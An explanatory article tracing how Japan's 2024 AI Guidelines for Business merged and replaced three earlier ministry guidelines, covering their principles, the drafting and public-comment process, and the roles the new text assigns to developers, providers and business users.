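# How Japan's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business Replaced Its Earlier AI Guidelines

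## The three earlier guidelines and who wrote them

On 19 April 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding text for companies that build, supply or use artificial intelligence. It replaced three earlier guidelines from 2017, 2019 and 2022. The ministries have since revised it several times, so lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) call the April 2024 text version 1.0.

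MIC issued two of the three older texts, the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" of 28 July 2017 (the 2017 Development Guidelines) and the "AI Utilization Guidelines" of 9 August 2019 (the 2019 Utilization Guidelines). The third was METI's "Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles", version 1.1, of 28 January 2022 (the METI Governance Guidelines). MIC's *意見公募要領* (2024), the notice inviting public comment on the draft of the merged text, lists all three. The Conference toward AI Network Society (the Conference), an expert body, wrote both MIC texts, and a separate METI group wrote the third. All of these documents, old and new, are soft law, meaning official guidance that has no legal force.

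### Takamatsu and the choice of soft law

The 2017 text grew out of a proposal Japan made to the G7 in 2016. Japan chaired the group that year and hosted its ministers for information and communications technology in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, the first such meeting in about twenty years according to MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*. Sanae Takaichi, who then headed MIC, gave her counterparts a short paper, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles for AI research and development. MIC used the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as its model.

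Two weeks earlier, *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (The Nation, 2016) had reported worries about AI programs running out of control or leaking personal information, and that the government wanted rules with which developers "will have to comply". Takaichi's proposal was much milder. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides by an MIC official, described it as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework".

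Tsuchiya's reasoning was that services using AI would cross borders over networks, so countries had to discuss the issues together. The 2017 text accordingly opened with "basic philosophies", which were to share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law, balance benefits against risks, favour no particular technology, spare developers any excessive burden, and revise the text whenever necessary. Most of these aims are reasons not to use a statute, since legislation is a poor fit for a text that foreign developers are supposed to adopt too and that is expected to keep changing.

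It is harder to tell how much weight such guidance carries inside Japan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites an interview with a Japanese expert, who said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey" and comply through sourcing, bidding and procurement, without any need for enforcement. This is one expert's view, prompted by a 2026 guideline for government procurement, where the state is the customer. The Conference had less success with its own principles. Five years after its first text, it noted in MIC's *Report 2022* (2022) that only some Japanese businesses and organisations had drawn up and published their own AI guidelines.

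### The Conference and the 2017 Development Guidelines

MIC set up the Conference in October 2016, six months after the Takamatsu meeting, as the successor to a study group on "AI networking", the linking of AI systems to one another and to the internet. It was to advise on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues that this would raise, and its listed tasks included contributing to the international discussion of development guidelines. Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University by the time of the 2024 merger, chaired it, and its members came from universities, companies and other private bodies. Minutes published by MIC (2022) list 22 Conference members as attending a joint session with a sister committee in April 2022, one by proxy. METI attended as an observer, without a vote on the text, well before the two ministries wrote anything together. The other observers included the Cabinet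 Office, the consumer and privacy authorities and several national research institutes.

The Conference published its first guidelines within a year, as part of a longer report that MIC announced in MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). They addressed developers only, and consisted of nine principles with comments on each:

- **Collaboration**: attention to whether AI systems can connect to and work with one another.
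- **Transparency**: attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments.
- **Controllability**: attention to whether humans, or another trustworthy AI, can supervise a system and if necessary stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it.
- **Safety**: no harm to life, body or property through actuators (the parts by which a machine moves things) or other devices.
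- **Security**: attention to the security of AI systems.
- **Privacy**: no infringement of the privacy of users or third parties.
- **Ethics**: respect for human dignity and individual autonomy. The comments place discrimination arising from biased training data here.
- **User assistance**: systems that support their users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Accountability**: efforts by developers to answer to users and other stakeholders.

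Eight of the nine principles came straight from the Takamatsu paper, and collaboration was added. The wording became lighter, in line with the promise not to overburden developers. In 2016 MIC had written of "ensuring" that humans could control AI systems and explain their behaviour. In Tsuchiya's English summary of the 2017 text, developers should "pay attention to" those same qualities and "make efforts" towards accountability.

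The guidelines' odd title reflects their purpose. MIC wanted guidelines that governments, companies and civil society in many countries would share, so the Conference wrote a draft for Japan to take to the G7 and the OECD rather than finished rules for Japanese firms. The title always kept the word "draft". As late as July 2022, the Conference was considering whether to change the name to make clear that the guidelines were also for use in Japan.

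### The Social Principles and the 2019 Utilization Guidelines

Guidelines written only for developers left a gap. In MIC's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), the Conference pointed out that an AI system can keep changing through learning after it leaves its developer, so the people who run it have to take some of the precautions. The Conference spent the next year turning that draft into full guidelines.

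Meanwhile, on 29 March 2019, the government as a whole adopted the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" (the Social Principles), which ranked above any single ministry's documents. The seven principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy protection; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Their aim was an "AI-Ready Society", which meant redesigning education, industry and public administration so that people could use AI safely. The principles were mainly for the state, above all its legislators and administrators. Developers and operators were to write their own principles under these.

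For that they needed practical help, and the Conference gave this as the place of its second text in MIC's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019). The 2019 Utilization Guidelines cover AI service providers, business users (public bodies and non-profit specialists included), consumers and data providers. Consumers carry a lighter load, unless they operate an AI system themselves, in which case they may have to take as much care as a developer. The ten principles are:

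1. **Proper utilization**: using AI within a proper scope, with a sensible division of roles between humans and machines.
2. **Data quality**: attention to the data from which a system learns.
3. **Collaboration**: as in 2017, with a warning that networks can amplify risks.
4. **Safety**
5. **Security**
6. **Privacy**
7. **Human dignity and individual autonomy**
8. **Fairness**: attention to bias, so that a system's judgments do not unfairly discriminate against individuals or groups.
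9. **Transparency**: verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgments, with no demand for source code or training data.
10. **Accountability**: explaining a decision to the person it affects, and compensating them where needed.

This document is much more practical than its predecessor. The Conference broke each principle into points and matched each point to the stages at which a user should consider it, from building a system through deployment to daily operation. It also worked through examples. For a system that judges from camera images whether someone may be about to commit a crime, the training data must not single out the residents of particular regions, and the people who label the data must keep their personal impressions out. The Conference also admitted that the principles can conflict. Keeping more logs makes a system easier to check, but it costs money and raises privacy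 concerns, and stronger privacy protection can lower accuracy.

### Influence on the G7 and the OECD

MIC has made large claims for this work. In slides for the Internet Governance Forum, a ministry official wrote that Japan "initiated the G7 discussion on AI" in 2016. Iida (2024), an assistant vice-minister at MIC who was also chairing the OECD's digital policy committee, drew a timeline from the Takamatsu proposal to the AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019 and the G20 adopted in June. *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), by the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, makes the more modest claim that Japan had been "actively supporting" the study of AI at the OECD since 2016. METI has said that the Social Principles also contributed to the OECD text.

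There is evidence for some of this. When G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they wrote in an annex to their declaration that they were building on the debate begun at Takamatsu, and they named the Conference's guidelines as an example of what had followed. A month later, the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris with MIC. Japan was a party to both, but seven governments agreed on the Turin annex, so it is better evidence than a ministry's slides.

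Outside accounts support a narrower claim. The Japan Times (2016) reported from Takamatsu that, by Takaichi's own account, ministers had generally supported her call for further discussion, which is not the same as agreeing to her eight principles. An institute at the University of Tokyo has written that the proposal "catalyzed international attention" to AI governance, but the institute is not fully independent, since the chair of METI's expert group works at the same university. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an independent survey of ethics guidelines around the world, lists the 2017 text and dates it some months before the principles of Microsoft and DeepMind. Its inclusion shows that researchers abroad knew of the text, but not whether anyone copied it.

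The OECD (2024) says that a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and civil society drafted its AI principles, drawing on a broad range of sources. None of these accounts traces a particular clause to a Japanese draft. Japan probably deserves credit for getting AI principles onto the G7's agenda early, but there is little evidence that it wrote the principles the OECD eventually adopted.

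### METI's procedure for companies

METI's Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented, led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, asked what a company would have to do in practice to follow the seven Social Principles. There were already plenty of principles by 2021, and METI did not add to them. The group's working group produced version 1.0 of the guidelines in July 2021 and version 1.1 the following January. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2025) lists them under "From Principle to Practice" in its timeline of Japanese policy.

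METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) addressed companies that develop AI systems, companies that operate them and companies that supply the data. Those who merely use a system fell outside. The core is a set of fourteen "action targets" arranged in a cycle, which METI called agile governance:

1. **Analysis.** The company examines what good and harm its AI system could do, whether society will accept it, and how much experience the company itself has with AI.
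2. **Goals.** It considers setting AI governance goals. A company that sees only minor risks may decline, but must be ready to explain why.
3. **Design.** It builds a management system that measures the gap between the goals and the present state of its AI, trains the staff responsible, shares information with other firms and prepares for incidents.
4. **Operation.** It keeps itself ready to explain to outsiders how the management system and each AI system are working, and considers publishing this.
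5. **Evaluation.** People independent of the design check whether it works, and the company considers asking customers, shareholders and experts.
6. **Re-analysis.** It goes back to the first step as conditions change.

After the first step, a company may decide not to build the system at all, or to limit it to low-risk uses. METI attached worked examples to the targets and left companies free to ignore them. It warned that following the guidelines did not prove compliance with the law, and it published them as a "living document" that it expected to revise repeatedly with the help of outside stakeholders.

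### The Conference reviews its own work

Eleven days after METI released version 1.1, the Conference's secretariat presented MIC's *AI開発ガイドライン及びAI利活用ガイドラインに関するレビュー* (2022), a review of the ministry's two guidelines. It first noted that international work had moved from writing principles to putting them into practice, and that the European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021. It then compared the guidelines with 67 documents from sixteen countries, the European Union, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

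It extracted 22 values from them. Sixteen were already in a comparison table that the Conference had made in 2019. The other six included robustness, responsibility, traceability, monitoring and auditing, and governance. The secretariat found nothing on robustness or governance in either Japanese text, but in July the Conference corrected the finding on robustness, pointing to a passage under the 2017 safety principle. Of 38 documents from national governments and the EU, 33 dealt with transparency and 30 with fairness, but none dealt with the Conference's signature theme, collaboration among AI systems, which it had added as a principle in 2017 and kept in 2019.

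The secretariat ended the February paper by asking whether the guidelines should cover company organisation and staff training, and whether they should allow for emergencies such as a pandemic. It also asked about developers with no special expertise, since building an AI system had become much easier.

The Conference took these up in *Report 2022*, published on 25 July, after further comparisons with 22 Japanese documents and with cases in which AI had caused trouble. It concluded that the existing principles already covered what had gone wrong in most of those cases, and that the problem was "one of effectiveness", that is, of getting people to apply them. Adding principles would not solve that, and some members wanted as few as possible. One member said that the 2017 text had played its "historical role" and that it was time to rethink its title, structure and content.

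The Conference also asked whether to merge its two guidelines into one, because the line between developing AI and using it was blurring. Both were MIC guidelines; the report mentions METI's only as a recent development in Japan. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Conference left these questions open but decided to go ahead with a review of both guidelines, without being bound by their existing framework.

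## How the single text was drafted and in what sense it replaced the others

On 26 May 2023, ten months after the Conference decided to review MIC's two guidelines, the AI Strategy Council widened the task in its "Tentative Summary of AI Issues". The Council, a panel of government advisers led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, was outside both ministries. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, was spreading fast, and the Council saw a need to consider revising the existing guidelines. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by the METI official Iino (2024), reports that it also wanted "guardrails" against the risks. According to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024), the Council asked only for revisions, and the two ministries responded with the idea of a single, easy-to-understand text for a wide range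 of businesses.

### Two committees and a G7 timetable

MIC and METI ran the project as a joint secretariat, but each kept its own experts. MIC used the Conference, still under Sudo. METI set up a new Study Group on AI Guidelines for Business, chaired by Watanabe, who had led the work on METI's 2022 guidelines. Each body had a working group under it. METI's press release *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) gives the impression that the ministries created both bodies for this project, but the Conference was almost seven years old when the work began. Their joint meeting in March 2024 was the Conference's 27th and the Study Group's third. MIC's minutes of that meeting, *合同会議 議事概要* (2024), also list two consulting firms in the secretariat, PwC Consulting alongside MIC and Boston Consulting Group alongside METI. How much of the drafting the firms did is unclear.

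The ministries also consulted about 100 experts, including company staff, researchers and people from civic and consumer groups. Lawyers, researchers and consultants did the more detailed work, and there were separate meetings with companies. This account comes from MIC and METI's overview of the draft, *「AI事業者ガイドライン」案 概要* (2024), in which the ministries present the breadth of the process as a source of the text's legitimacy. Several organisations later asked the ministries to disclose how the process had worked, and the ministries took note of the request.

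The timetable followed the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for generative AI. The process began at the Hiroshima summit in the same month as the Council's paper. G7 leaders issued a statement in October 2023, and their digital ministers completed a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" on 1 December. MIC and METI had their draft ready by 21 December. Their accompanying slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2023), explained that the draft already included the G7's guiding principles and its code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. The ministries hoped to publish the final text in March 2024. Watanabe later said that the need to respond to the Hiroshima AI Process, at a time when other countries were announcing regulations, had left little time for the work.

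Japan had just helped negotiate the G7 documents, so the ministries could hardly rewrite them for domestic use. Some commenters objected that the draft told businesses to "comply" with the Hiroshima principles, which suggests legal force, although the G7 had used milder language. The ministries kept the word, saying they were quoting the Japanese translation. At least eleven submitters, including Google and Microsoft's Japanese arm, asked for a clearer definition of "advanced AI systems", and the ministries replied that the definition came from the Hiroshima process.

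### What the public comments changed

The public could comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024. The ministries counted 3,947 comments, 441 from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The number of individuals was probably smaller than 3,506, because MIC's call for comments limited each one to 400 characters and anyone with more to say had to file several. The organisations averaged more than nine comments each. They included technology companies, business federations, broadcasters, publishers, a consumer association and an Osaka group that campaigns against discrimination towards the Buraku, a historically outcast minority.

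MIC and METI's *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024) estimates that about 60 per cent of the comments concerned copyright, 20 per cent the content and clarity of the draft, and 20 per cent AI policy in general and other matters. Timing partly explains the copyright share. Watanabe told the March meeting that a separate consultation on AI and copyright had drawn 24,000 comments and partly affected this one.

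The ministries answered the main points in a longer document, MIC and METI's *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024), and often gave the new wording. The change that best shows their idea of soft law is in the preface. In the December draft, they had written that all businesses working with AI should recognise a duty to use it to improve human society. One commenter thought that declaring a duty went too far. In the revised sentence, businesses should recognise how much AI affects society and "be conscious of using it to develop human society better" (the ministries' later English translation). Industry bodies had also asked the ministries to replace "should" with phrases such as "is expected to" throughout the text. In reply, the ministries offered only the change to this one sentence.

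They did make that substitution in a passage on business abroad. The draft had said that companies should act in line with local law and stakeholders' expectations. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and JEITA, the electronics industry's association, pointed out that a company has to obey the law but may decide how far to meet expectations. The ministries agreed to separate the two, so that companies should comply with local law but are only expected to respond to what stakeholders want. The distinction is missing from the provisional English translation of version 1.1, in which companies "should obey local laws and fulfill stakeholders' expectations".

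Many of the other edits also eased an expectation, usually at the request of a company or industry body, but some added to one. The draft had asked businesses to show stakeholders the advantages of using an AI system, and after a comment from an individual, the ministries added the accompanying risks. They received conflicting requests about logs, the records of what a system has done. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted companies to keep records of the works used in training long enough for rights holders to seek redress, while the Asia Internet Coalition Japan, an industry group, feared that long storage would threaten privacy. The ministries set no period and told businesses to consider how long to keep logs based on what they would need to find the cause of an accident, prevent another or establish liability.

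### What the ministries left for later

By far the most common reply was that the ministries had received the opinion and would refer to it in future revisions. This was an easy reply to give because they had promised to keep updating the document, and it let them postpone responding to some of the most important criticisms.

The ministries had built the text around three roles: AI developer, AI provider and AI business user. Google, the US Chamber of Commerce, LINE Yahoo and others warned that international discussions used different categories, namely developers, deployers and users, so a company that would be a "deployer" abroad could be an "AI business user" in Japan. They feared needless confusion as rules converged internationally, and asked for a review at a suitable time. The ministries promised only to bear this in mind, which is understandable, as they would have had to reorganise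 most of the document two months before publication.

The failure to separate high-risk from low-risk uses is harder to excuse, because the ministries described their approach as risk-based, with precautions in proportion to the danger. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, pointed out that the appendix listed risks without making this distinction. It proposed a definition of high risk that would include systems deciding whether a person qualifies for housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. Companies that develop or deploy such systems would assess their impact and publicly state that they had done so. The ministries noted the proposal. When other commenters asked what level of risk the passages on profiling referred to, the ministries said they had not specified one because it depended on the model and the service. Each company therefore has to decide how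 risky its system is before it can tell how much precaution the guidelines call for.

Copyright drew the most comments but led to very little new text. Many people objected to developers training AI on artists' work without permission, and to systems that imitated a living artist's style. Others thought that current law was good for AI development and should not change. Publishers and a group of anti-piracy lawyers wanted the guidelines to rule out training on material known to come from pirate sites, citing an estimate that such sites had cost the manga industry about 381.8 billion yen in 2023. MIC and METI replied that the guidelines already assumed compliance with the law, and added a note on the work of a government subcommittee on copyright. The guidelines had no legal force and could not have changed the Copyright Act, but they could have discouraged the use of pirated material, as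 the publishers asked.

### Too heavy for some firms, too weak for others

The sharpest disagreement was about how the guidelines would affect companies. *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対する意見書* (2024), submitted by the Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, describes the burden in most detail. The association expected the provisions on verification, explanation and documentation to require a lot of record-keeping, which could slow down start-ups with few staff. Companies would also have to reveal how they collected data and trained their models, which may be the core of what they sell. The draft limited such disclosure to what was "socially reasonable", but the association thought companies would find this very hard to judge. It wanted expectations to vary with the type of model, the company's part in developing it and the harm it could do. It also asked what a company would gain by following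 the guidelines, suggested certification, and reserved its final opinion.

The ministries kept the documentation provision but added that companies need not use paper or any particular format, as long as they can easily find the records later. They answered the general complaint by pointing to a sentence already in the draft, under which businesses act voluntarily and within their resources.

The argument came up again on 14 March 2024, when the Conference and METI's study group held a 90-minute joint meeting online. Yoshinaga, a member of the METI group, said businesses often reported that there were too many demands. Yoshinaga answered that the cases and checklist items were only examples, and that each company should start with what it could do and build its own system, but conceded that few countries had written soft law in such detail. Tachibana, a METI official, thought worked examples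 would help companies see which items mattered in their own case. The first example dealt with AI used in hiring.

This answer is convincing for the appendix, where the ministries left it to each company whether to adopt the suggested practices. It is less convincing for the main text, which contains many sentences with "should". It also assumes that companies will believe it. In a comment that the ministries attribute jointly to Google, JEITA, the Japan Deep Learning Association and others, the submitters argued that Japanese firms tend to treat guidelines as binding in practice, while foreign firms see no duty to follow them, so the two would compete on unequal terms. They asked the ministries to add that businesses, once they have identified the risks, need to act only as far as they think necessary. The ministries noted the comment but did not change the text. The submitters' claim fits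 what the Japanese expert said in the 2026 interview, though Google and the industry associations had an obvious interest in making it.

Other members of the committees worried about the opposite problem. Shimamura, from a study group under the Conference, said that a company handling high-risk AI could choose not to follow the guidelines. Shimamura wanted incentives, like METI's existing certification for companies that digitise their business. Endo, a Conference member, suggested letting companies that followed the guidelines declare this publicly. The minutes record no direct reply from either ministry on incentives, only Watanabe's remark that the comments on this and other subjects were very important. Hirano, the Conference's vice-chair, was more confident. He had told international meetings that soft law works in Japan, and gave mask-wearing during the pandemic as an example. But he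 added that companies still had to show this for AI by following the guidelines.

At the end of the meeting the members agreed without objection to leave the final edits to Sudo and Watanabe. On 19 April the ministries reported the result to the AI Strategy Council and published version 1.0, just under eleven months after the Council's paper.

### What "replace" means here

METI wrote that it and MIC had "integrated and updated" the three earlier guidelines, and MIC wrote of merging or updating them, but neither ministry announced in April that it was withdrawing any. The preface to the new guidelines has firmer wording. In the provisional English translation in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), the ministries describe the text as "newly established" and say they want to help businesses that refer to it "instead of the existing guidelines". Public bodies that use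 AI count as businesses for this purpose.

The clause is about which document to consult. It is not a repeal, which ends a law's force from a certain date, so that duties under it lapse and courts stop applying it to new cases. The three earlier guidelines had no legal force to end. The government's advice changed on 19 April 2024, but a company that had based its AI policy on the 2019 text broke no rule by keeping that policy after that date, just as it would have broken none by ignoring the text before.

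The words "instead of" mean that the new text replaces the earlier guidelines, so where they differ, a business should follow the new one. A compilation, such as a handbook, would have left the earlier documents in use with equal authority. The new text is most like a new edition of a technical standard. People may still look up the old edition to see where a phrase came from, but they can no longer cite it as current advice. In their March 2024 overview, MIC and METI also aimed for consistency with the earlier guidelines, so that companies' AI governance could develop without a break.

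The new text replaces the earlier guidelines only for the groups it addresses. The 2019 Utilization Guidelines also covered consumers and data providers, but the ministries left both out of the new document's scope. In version 1.1 they refer consumers to a handbook from the Consumer Affairs Agency. The ministries say they built the new text on the Social Principles of 2019, which it does not replace.

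Since the merger, officials have treated the three earlier guidelines as part of the history of the Business Guidelines. Iino's slides of August 2024 include them in a timeline of the text's development, alongside documents from the OECD, UNESCO and the EU. An English overview from MIC describes the current text as "integrating three guidelines in Japan".

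## What the 2024 text kept, changed and left out

A firm might buy a trained AI model, adapt it with data about past job applicants and sell employers a tool that ranks new ones. Before April 2024, that firm had reason to consult all three older guidelines. Adapting a model is a form of development, so MIC's 2017 text was relevant. The 2019 text also applied because the firm sold an AI service, and METI's 2022 guidelines offered a procedure for managing the risks. Employers who bought the tool needed only the 2019 text, because METI's guidelines left out companies that merely use AI. The firm and its customers now use the same document, whose main part alone runs to more than 35 pages.

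### The layout

MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) explains that the main part covers "why" and "what", meaning the society Japan wants to build with AI and the efforts businesses should make towards it, while the appendix covers "how". The main part opens with definitions, continues with a long Part 2 for all businesses, and ends with one part for each role. The appendix follows the same order, with explanations and examples. It also contains a checklist, notes on using older contract guidelines, hypothetical cases that each involve several businesses, and a list of foreign sources. The ministries had already chosen this layout in MIC and METI's *Outline of the draft "AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024), published in January, and they kept it in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026).

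Most of the older material is easy to find in the 2024 text. According to the April outline, MIC's two texts went into the common guiding principles and the parts for each role, and METI's text became the basis of a section on governance. The opening "basic philosophies" (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) come from the Social Principles. The G7's Hiroshima rules have their own section.

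In the parts for each role, the ministries drew on foreign documents as well as MIC's old principles. MIC and METI's *別添9.海外ガイドライン等の参照先* (2024) lists ten foreign documents and matches them to passages in the guidelines. For the advice on preparing training data, for example, it cites sections on reliability and harmful bias in a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

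### What counts as AI

The Conference had written its guidelines with continuously learning systems in mind. In 2024 the ministries kept the reference to learning in their definition and added autonomy. MIC and METI's *AI 事業者ガイドライン（第 1.01 版）* (2024), the edition updated in November that year, defines an "AI system" as a system containing software that operates with varying degrees of autonomy and can learn during use. It defines "AI" as an abstract concept that includes these systems as well as machine-learning software and programs. The ministries acknowledge that there is no agreed definition, and they print two others for reference, one from the OECD and one from a Japanese industrial standard based on an international one. Both describe a system by its outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions and content, and neither requires it to keep learning.

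The difference could matter for the hiring tool. Many vendors fix a model before they sell it, so it does not learn from the applicants it ranks. On a strict reading, the tool might fall outside the ministries' definition of an AI system, although it would clearly meet the OECD's. The ministries almost certainly did not intend this, since they define an "AI model" as the product of machine learning on training data and say that the guidelines cover all possible AI systems and services. But they could have avoided the problem by adopting one of the definitions they quote.

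### Who has a role and who has none

The older texts divided up the field differently:

| Who | 2017 Development Guidelines | 2019 Utilization Guidelines | METI Governance Guidelines | Business Guidelines, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds AI systems | Developer | Not the main audience | Developer | AI developer |
| Offers AI as a service | Not addressed | AI service provider | Operator | AI provider |
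| Uses AI in its business | Not addressed | Business user | Only if it also operates the system | AI business user |
| Consumer | Not addressed | Addressed, with a lighter load | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Supplies data | Not addressed | Data provider | Data provider | Not addressed |

An AI developer builds the model and the system around it, which includes collecting data, training and testing. An AI provider puts an AI system into an application, a product or a business process and supplies the result to others. An AI business user uses that system or service in its own business. The position of providers changed most, because the Conference treated them as a kind of user in 2019 and the 2024 text gives them a part of their own. We Count's *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines*, a short catalogue entry by an inclusive-design project, describes the 2019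 text as guidance for "AI users", especially service providers and business users.

The hiring firm is an AI provider, and the employers are AI business users. It is less clear whether the firm is also an AI developer. Developers train models, and the advice to them includes a point on further training a model that someone else has trained. But MIC and METI add in a footnote that providers and business users who fine-tune or retrain a model should try to ensure safety in the same way as developers, which implies that a firm can adapt a model and still be a provider. Since one company can have several roles, it would be prudent for the firm to read the parts for both developers and providers.

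The guidelines no longer address consumers. The ministries call them "non-business users", a group that also includes anyone, such as a job applicant, who benefits from AI or is harmed by it without using it in business. The 2019 text included some precautions for consumers to take themselves, but in the new one they appear mainly as people whom businesses must inform and protect. For instance, a business user should try to spare them unintended disadvantages. This is reasonable for job applicants, who can do little about the tool that ranks them, but less helpful to someone using a chatbot at home, who has to look elsewhere for advice.

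The omission of data providers is a bigger change, because both the 2019 text and METI's guidelines had covered them. The ministries instead made whoever receives the data responsible for handling it. They stated this on the April slide about the three roles, but not on the equivalent January slide. Suppose the hiring firm buys old application files from a recruitment agency. METI's guidelines had advice for both, but the 2024 text has advice only for the firm, which must judge the quality and legality of files it did not collect. However, the rule also works when data has no identifiable supplier, as with data from sensors.

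### Where the old principles went

The Conference's nine principles of 2017 and ten of 2019 overlap a good deal. The ten common guiding principles cover all of them, but many no longer have their own heading.

| Older principle | Source | Place in the Business Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 2017 and 2019 | 10 Innovation, as interconnectivity and interoperability |
| Transparency | 2017 and 2019 | 6 Transparency |
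| Controllability | 2017 | 2 Safety, as a single point |
| Safety | 2017 and 2019 | 2 Safety |
| Security | 2017 and 2019 | 5 Ensuring security |
| Privacy | 2017 and 2019 | 4 Privacy protection |
| Ethics | 2017 | 1 Human-centric; discrimination comes under 3 Fairness |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | 2019 | 1 Human-centric |
| User assistance | 2017 | 1 Human-centric, as user support |
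| Accountability | 2017 and 2019 | 7 Accountability |
| Proper utilization | 2019 | 2 Safety, as proper use; human judgment also comes under 3 Fairness |
| Data quality | 2019 | 2 Safety, as proper training; biased data comes under 3 Fairness |
| Fairness | 2019 | 3 Fairness |

The remaining two headings are 8 Education/literacy and 9 Ensuring fair competition. Neither was a principle in MIC's texts.

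The 2024 text's top-level list of ten principles follows the Social Principles almost exactly. It splits one of their seven principles, which combined fairness, accountability and transparency, into three. It also adds safety, which had no heading in the Social Principles but was in both of MIC's texts. Literacy, fair competition and innovation therefore came from the Social Principles. The Conference had not made fair competition or innovation principles for developers, but MIC's summary of the Conference's 2017 report includes "innovative research and development and fair competition" among the ideals of a future society.

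Six of the twelve distinct principles from MIC's Conference, counting ethics and human dignity as one, still have their own headings in the 2024 text. The other six, none of which had a heading in the Social Principles, lost theirs but supply much of the detail under the new headings. Safety, for example, has three subheadings, and two of them, proper use and proper training, were full principles in 2019.

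The ministries cut back the controllability principle the most. In the main part of the 2024 text, it is one point in a list under safety. Under that point, businesses should ensure that humans can control an AI system, with monitoring and intervention as needed, in proportion to how serious and how likely a violation of rights would be. The ministries dropped the 2017 text's references to supervision by another AI and to stopping or disconnecting a system, but they tied controllability more closely to the level of risk.

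The 2024 text placed collaboration, the Conference's signature theme, under innovation, which changed its meaning. The Conference had worried about what might happen as AI systems were connected over networks. In the 2017 text, MIC set the goal of a human-centred "Wisdom Network Society", to be reached through the sound development of "AI networking". The ministries replaced that vision with Society 5.0, the government's broader concept of a society that merges digital and physical space. Under innovation, companies should make their systems interoperable with others' and follow standard specifications where these exist. The earlier warning about risks spreading through networks remains only in scattered places, such as among the things a company should explain to stakeholders under accountability.

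Some smaller changes add to what businesses should consider. The 2017 safety principle covered life, body and property, and the ministries added mental harm and the environment. Under the 2019 text, companies did not have to disclose source code or training data. The new text exempts algorithms and source code but not training data, and it includes methods of data collection and labelling among the information a company might provide. Privacy and trade secrets still limit how much a company has to reveal.

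The wording also varies in strength. MIC and METI write that businesses "should" avoid violating human rights and causing physical harm. For fairness, security, transparency and accountability, they generally write that it "is important" to act. They describe literacy, fair competition and innovation as work to do with society, and write that action on these "is expected". They mostly use the strongest general wording where the law already sets limits.

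### What the hiring firm and its customers should do

Parts 3 to 5 add twelve points for developers, eleven for providers and seven for business users. The ministries arrange the points in each part by stage, much as the Conference had matched its 2019 principles to stages of use. No role has additional points on human-centricity, literacy or fair competition, though the common principles still apply.

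Because the hiring firm is adapting an existing model, it should check that the original is suitable, including whether the licence permits commercial use and what data its maker trained it on. It should collect applicants' data properly and handle it lawfully. It should train on representative data and look for unfair bias, while accepting that it cannot remove bias completely. It should also record how it collected and labelled the data and which algorithms it used, as far as possible in a form that a third party could verify, though it need not publish all of these records.

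As a provider, the firm should consider whether its customers' circumstances differ from those the developer had in mind. A tool adapted using applications for sales jobs, for example, may rank engineers badly. The firm should regularly check the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning for bias, and if necessary press the original developer to reassess the model. The ministries also want providers to consider whether their user interface arbitrarily restricts people's judgment, as a screen that shows an employer only the ten highest-ranked applicants would. The firm should also tell employers what the tool can and cannot do, and draw up terms of service and a privacy policy.

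Employers should keep to the use the provider intended and watch for bias in what they enter. The most specific advice concerns using AI to evaluate people. In the April outline, MIC and METI call for "a reasonable judgment by humans" whenever a business uses an AI output for this purpose. In the full text of November 2024, they add that the employer should tell applicants it is using AI, guard against automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily) and explain itself to applicants who ask.

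The 2019 text already included the idea of explaining a decision to the person affected. It also mentioned compensation where needed, but the accountability principle in the new main part has no equivalent request. Under that principle, companies should instead settle by contract who is responsible for what, and prepare a policy for cases where stakeholders are harmed. The contract helps the firm and the employer divide the blame, but a rejected applicant is not a party to it.

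MIC and METI kept the Conference's admission that principles can conflict, but put it in the part for developers. Aiming for accuracy may weaken privacy or fairness, and protecting privacy too strictly may weaken transparency. The ministries advise developers to consider the risk to the business and the effect on society when they decide. They do not rank the principles, so the hiring firm has to decide for itself which should take priority.

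### METI's cycle becomes everybody's

METI's agile governance cycle is now the last section of Part 2, and its steps are much the same. The appendix has a longer version with action targets and hypothetical examples. The ministries acknowledge that this version is based on METI's 2022 guidelines.

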